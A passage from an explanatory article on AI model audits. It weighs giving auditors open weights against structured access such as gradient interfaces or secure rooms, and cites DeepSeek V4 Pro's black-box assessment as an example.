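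The paper also recommends that auditors see material outside the model, such as its documentation, training data and code, and the developer's own test results. Published weights include none of this. An outsider with DeepSeek's weights can retrain the model, but can't use them to check how thoroughly the company filtered its data or how its committee calculated a safety margin.

Companies could give auditors most of the technical advantages of weight access without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let auditors run gradient calculations or fine-tuning through a special interface, or work with the model in a secure room on the company's premises. Contracts could penalise leaks, and the public would still have only the ordinary interface.

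Such access gives thieves more ways to reach the weights, because each additional person or connection is a potential weakness. Supporting an audit can also take up a developer's time shortly before a release. The developer may choose agreeable auditors, limit what they test or stop them from publishing. By contrast, anyone can examine a public model without permission, and others can more easily check a disputed result. A regulator could reduce this difference by choosing the auditors and requiring developers to give them access, which would also address part of the complaint about concentrated power.

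Open weights don't guarantee a thorough audit either. DeepSeek publishes the weights for V4 Pro, but Concordia described its assessment as black-box API testing. For the next assessment, DeepSeek could ask for fine-tuning tests and give the auditor the unreleased weights before DeepSeek's committee votes, while DeepSeek can still decide not to publish them.
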